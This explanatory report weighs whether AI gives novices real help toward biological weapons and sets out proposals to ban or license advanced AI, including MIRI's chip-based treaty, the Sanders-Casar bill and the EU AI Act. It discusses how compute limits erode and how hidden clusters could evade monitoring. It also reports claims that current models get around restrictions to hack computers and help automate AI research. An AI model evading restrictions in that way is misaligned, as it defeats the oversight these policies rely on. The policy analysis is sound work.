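AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results in reports called system cards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

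Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic has protected its strongest models as though they might meet the lower threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so partly because its own trials had found that AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied its stricter biological safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

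These judgements cover newer models than the laboratory trial did, but they come from companies assessing their own products. A company might understate a danger to sell a model, or exaggerate it to advertise the model's power. Safeguards also matter, because the public normally uses models with them on. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards of the time.

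### Can the skill be put into words?

Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies germ-weapons programmes, thinks people overrate written instructions. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for making an anthrax weapon but still took five years to produce it. The weapon's designers had to come and work beside the staff, who then had to adapt the method to local equipment and conditions.

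She argues that much of the missing skill is collective. Some of it exists only in a team whose members are used to working together, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Scientists may also do something essential without noticing, so they could not describe it to a chatbot. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise compares laboratory training to an apprenticeship and stresses the muscle memory that delicate procedures require.

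Others think much of what is called tacit skill is unwritten only because nobody had a reason to write it down. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded part of the barrier. The virology test supports them to some extent, since experts turned many of their practical lessons into questions with definite answers. In the laboratory trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive without a mentor, a much better result than the researchers had expected. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, so video may convey some of what text cannot.

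Both sides can cite the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Ouagrham-Gormley says that beginners can't tell when an AI system is wrong, and many participants acted on wrong plans. But beginners have less need to catch errors if the system rarely makes them, so her argument about beginners weakens as models improve. Her argument about teams does not depend on the models' accuracy.

Her other main point is that turning a germ into a weapon requires producing it in quantity, keeping it stable and spreading it, and each stage needs different skills. This is persuasive for a large arsenal like the Soviet one, but less so for a germ that spreads from person to person, since the attacker would not need to produce enough to infect everyone directly.

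### What the answer would mean for the law

If new trials find that AI models give novices little help, fear of novices making germs will be a poor reason to ban or license the models. Governments could instead rely on controlling laboratories and materials. Ouagrham-Gormley recommends export controls, which force a secret programme to assemble equipment that may not be compatible. She also recommends inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and thinks that even inspections that catch nobody would disrupt secret work, because people hide or destroy things when they expect a visit.

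She would also have governments study how scientists actually use AI before regulating it. But good evidence takes a long time to gather. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended, and the analysis of the bad advice followed nearly nine months later. By then the companies had released several generations of better models, so a government that waits for a trial of each model will be regulating old ones.

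Large uplift would most weaken laboratory licensing, because a novice with bad intentions would not apply for a licence. In a hypothetical case where ten such people try to make a dangerous germ each year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent a year. If AI raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 percent. Experienced forecasters expect a smaller effect on the overall danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

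If models gave novices large uplift, governments would have a stronger case for restricting the models themselves, either by banning those with dangerous biological skill or by licensing companies that can keep that skill from the public. Neither measure would remove copies that people had already downloaded. The case for resilience would also be stronger, whatever governments did about new models, because resilience would help against anyone who had such a copy.

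AI might instead help trained biologists much more than beginners, since they can judge its advice and already have laboratories. Background checks and supervision would then matter more, because the most likely attacker would be someone like the scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. A ban on AI that can help with biology would also do more harm, since it would take a useful tool away from thousands of honest researchers.

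Robots are a better fit for licensing. As long as automated laboratories are expensive and few companies own them, a regulator could require those companies to check their customers and refuse dangerous orders, much as George Church proposed for machines that make DNA. This would work less well if the machines became cheap enough for people to keep at home.

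## Banning or licensing advanced AI

Governments could restrict AI models as well as laboratories and materials, and in 2025 and 2026 campaigners and legislators drafted rules to do so. The two most developed proposals, a draft treaty and an American bill, both combine a ban with licensing.

Both rely partly on a compute threshold, a legal limit based on the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers write these large numbers as powers of ten, so a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a trillion trillion operations.

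### A treaty based on chips

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using today's AI.

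The treaty would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels".

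Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone could therefore break the training rules with a small hidden cluster, but only slowly.

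To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, informants and challenge inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. This is harder than tracking uranium, because the same chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours. Inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices to build into them.

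Better algorithms would undermine all these limits, so the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. The second category would presumably include ways to train one model across many small, scattered clusters. Governments would enforce these rules partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. This treaty would try to control both material and knowledge, whereas the nuclear regime mostly monitors material.

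Scher and colleagues write that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction. They expect the world to lose some benefits of AI under their treaty, and the United States to lose its lead. They also expect the treaty to risk exposing secrets to inspectors and to create some openings for authoritarian rule. They believe it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but say that advances in AI "could hurt its efficacy" and that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

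By one estimate, if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the same estimate is that the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb test, so an incomplete ban on AI could lose its effect sooner than American nuclear secrecy did.

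### The American bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. In September he proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

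Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Their earlier summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, so it could have included a model that only equalled people. The difference in wording matters because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day they announced the bill, and the company's president said the model might qualify as AGI.

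For systems not covered by that permanent ban, the bill would impose a moratorium followed by licensing. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the moratorium would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and last until a federal review process was working. That threshold is ten times the one in MIRI's treaty. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

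The department would also monitor models for dangerous abilities and supervise their removal. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with a violation.

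The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, doubts that American limits would lead China to restrain itself. Casar replies in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* that Chinese developers currently train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China too. This could reduce leakage, but a pause would not stop Chinese developers from inventing their own methods or copying existing American models.

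Congress has not acted on the bill. Its two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If neither passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, both will expire and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. If Congress did pass the bill, President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered officials to call AI "super intelligence", which would make it harder to discuss a ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense.

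The elections do not show that voters want such a ban. Landes reports that roughly 45 American communities voted on measures about data centres and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The restrictions may still slow AI development by limiting where companies can put their chips.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

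### Would the bill ban today's AI?

The American bill would ban superintelligence and any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits the bill forbids. Schlangen also points out that the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and never defines recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds better AI.

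Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomes AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. But he also says the bill would immediately halt dangerous abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. Banning some existing systems may therefore be part of the bill's purpose. Schlangen's objection is still a good one, because a company needs to know which systems it must shut down.

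The ban on helping to design weapons would be especially hard to apply. Even Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not establish whether the AI models of 2025 helped or hindered novices. A court would face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to send someone to prison. If the bill instead covered any model that gave a biologist useful information, it could cover much ordinary software.

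The bill partly follows Katalina Hernandez's advice to forbid the steps that lead to danger instead of waiting for the outcome. But she wanted exact thresholds, and the bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" is vague. A regulator could make it more precise by specifying a test, for example that a system breaks the rule if researchers using it finish a standard set of experiments in half the usual time.

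Schlangen also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Hernandez would consider this standard too lenient, since she wants companies to be liable regardless of intent. Punishing recklessness seems reasonable when a single violation might be irreversible, but it is much harsher if engineers can't tell whether their system has a forbidden trait. That uncertainty might lead them to avoid useful, lawful work, just as scientists may avoid permitted virus research under the American policy of 2026.

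Some people who fear superintelligence want something less sweeping. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the danger but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

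### Oversight without a ban

The European Union regulates powerful AI models but does not ban any level of intelligence. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need a licence to train or release the model.

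Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine a model, order a company to make it safer, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. A fine of that size might deter ordinary negligence, but a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions could treat it as a cost of doing business.

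The American government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created a process for developers to share advanced models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Neither arrangement requires developers to hold a licence that the government could revoke.

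Voluntary rules can help when companies want to behave well but fear losing customers to a careless rival, because each company can see what the others have promised. The rules are weaker when a company changes its mind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The company making such a promise decides for itself when the danger is serious enough to stop or pause. Casar argues that no other industry gets to set its own limits on risk in this way.

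Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, developers would have to give information about their AI systems to a Department of Energy programme before deployment, according to MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Officials would analyse the information and help prepare recommendations for Congress. The paper describes the bill as an exciting step towards preventing extinction, even though it does not ban superintelligence.

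Many prohibitionists can support such a bill because a government must be able to find and examine dangerous models before it can enforce a ban on them. But if the rules require an examination only before deployment, a company might use its most capable model internally for months before a regulator sees it. If the main fear is AI that helps build more powerful AI, the regulator needs access to models during development.

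### How expertise wears away a threshold

Every compute threshold becomes less strict as researchers learn to do more with the same amount of computing. Suppose a dangerous ability needs *C* FLOP today, the legal limit is *L*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year. The number of years before someone can reach that ability within the limit is

*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*r*)

If the ability needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, researchers have to become 100 times as efficient. At three times a year, they would do so in about 4.2 years. The table applies the same calculation to the three limits in the proposals and the AI Act:

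| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fits under 10<sup>25</sup> (American pause, EU duties) | Fits under 10<sup>24</sup> (MIRI's ban) | Fits under 10<sup>22</sup> (no permission needed under MIRI's treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |

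The last column shows the biggest problem for MIRI's treaty. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today could be trained in about a week on 16 chips after 8.4 years, and nobody would have to report the training to an inspector. The coalition could lower its limits to compensate, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

Work by Ho and colleagues from December 2025 supports the slower published rates of about three to six times a year. The rate of about 60 times a year comes from a MIRI analysis published the same month, and it measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Later developers know that the task is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the stronger model's answers, advantages that are not available to anyone trying to build something unprecedented.

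The right rate therefore depends on what the law is meant to prevent. Nobody has built a superintelligence to copy, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to how long a compute limit would prevent one. If a released model can already help someone make a pathogen, the catch-up rate is more relevant, because the aim is to stop others from matching that model. Toner draws the same distinction between restricting the most advanced AI and restricting a fixed level of ability.

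A ban on research could slow both kinds of progress by discouraging people from looking for better methods. The limit on training would prevent large experiments to test those methods, and developers trying to catch up would have no new frontier models to learn from. The table's rate of 1.5 times a year illustrates what a successful research ban might achieve. At that rate, MIRI's ban would keep the same ability out of reach for more than 11 years, so the treaty depends heavily on its research rules.

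A research ban might not slow progress this much. An algorithm is easy to hide and send abroad, as the American government found with encryption. People can also get more from an existing model by connecting it to better tools or letting it work longer on each problem, and a limit on training covers neither. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that efficiency will keep improving steadily. Researchers may already have found the easiest improvements, or some abilities may need large amounts of computing however good the methods become.

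### How AI compares with the weapons

Advanced AI resembles a nuclear programme in its need for scarce equipment and resembles biology in its wide civilian use:

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choke point** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some listed ingredients, but no single essential one | Weak, because germs multiply | Advanced chips, while they remain necessary |
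| **People with relevant skills** | Few bomb designers, many nuclear engineers | Many industrial chemists | Many biologists, few with weapons experience | Thousands of researchers and engineers |
| **Commercial value** | Electricity is valuable, but the bomb has no market | Very large for ordinary chemicals | Very large in medicine and farming | Very large, and companies compete to sell the most capable models |
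| **Visibility** | Large plants and detectable traces | Arsenals are easier to find than small batches | Work can fit in a small room | Large data centres are visible, but their calculations are not |

Governments have a better chance of enforcing a ban on AI than one on dangerous biology because AI depends on chips. An inspector can count the chips in a building and see how much electricity it uses. But this works only while dangerous AI needs a large data centre, and the previous calculation shows how that could change. Controls on uranium are more durable because better engineering can reduce the amount a bomb needs but cannot eliminate the need for it.

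Commercial value is a greater obstacle to banning advanced AI than it was to banning nuclear weapons. Governments could forbid nuclear weapons without forbidding nuclear power stations, and electricity companies had no reason to want a bomb. An AI company makes its product more valuable by making it more capable, so a ban would stop the work its investors are paying for. Encryption controls collapsed partly because ordinary businesses needed encryption. AI companies and their customers are likely to resist a ban for the same reason, unless they come to fear AI themselves.

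AI also differs in how it stores expertise. When a weapons laboratory stops training designers, its skills start to fade. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy exactly and keep for decades. If the model can do AI research, some of the skill survives without the people who had it. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

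A treaty that leaves existing models in use faces a difficult problem. Prohibitionists hope that a ban would shrink the supply of experts, but a permitted model might help a small hidden group do work that once needed many experts. The group would still need chips for its experiments. Governments could also restrict what monitored facilities let existing models do, but this would require much closer inspection than just counting training operations.

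A breach would also be hard to reverse, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. The OPCW could watch workers destroy tonnes of nerve agent and measure what remained. The American bill would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but deleting one copy would not prove that no others existed. This is a reason to prefer rules that stop dangerous training before it finishes over rules that remove a dangerous model afterwards.

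### Deciding when to stop

Countries joining a ban on superintelligence will want to know what would end the ban, because superintelligence might cure diseases if people learned to control it. A ban on nerve gas needs no plan for ending, since hardly anyone expects nerve gas to become useful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies this question for an agreement that caps the computing used in training.

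Finke found that earlier treaties on weapons and the environment mainly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave, and that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He therefore judges possible exit conditions by four criteria. He considers the most important to be how accurately they reflect the danger. The others are how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

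It is easy to verify that a ban's expiry date has passed, but that doesn't show that AI has become safe. Companies that expected the ban to end on that date could spend the preceding years preparing for a race. Governments could instead wait for a panel of experts to agree that the danger had fallen, which is close to what Browne and the other signatories of the 2025 statement wanted. But governments may disagree with the panel about which dangers matter. Companies would also have huge sums at stake in the panel's decision, so regulatory capture would be a constant risk.

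A law could also list scientific problems that researchers must solve before advanced AI is allowed, such as proving mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements. People would agree more easily on whether someone had produced a proof than on whether superintelligence was safe in general. But a proof covers only the requirements people thought to write down, so a system could meet them all and still be dangerous.

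Finke recommends combining a fixed period with expert judgment. Governments would create a new organisation when the ban began, and at the end of the period the organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. Governments could then start before agreeing on what safe AI requires, which may be the only way to start, but this would postpone their hardest disagreement. A government that suspected the organisation would never be satisfied might refuse to join or prepare to leave.

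Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice, a month more than the NPT requires. Finke chose this period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is around four months. Members would therefore have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. But four months could be too long if that country already had idle chips, or if data centres could be built faster.

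The length of the ban has to fit how quickly its limits weaken. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what now takes almost 6 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Finke accepts that a cap on computing would not pause AI by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. An organisation that spent ten years deciding when to raise the limit might have to keep lowering it during that time.
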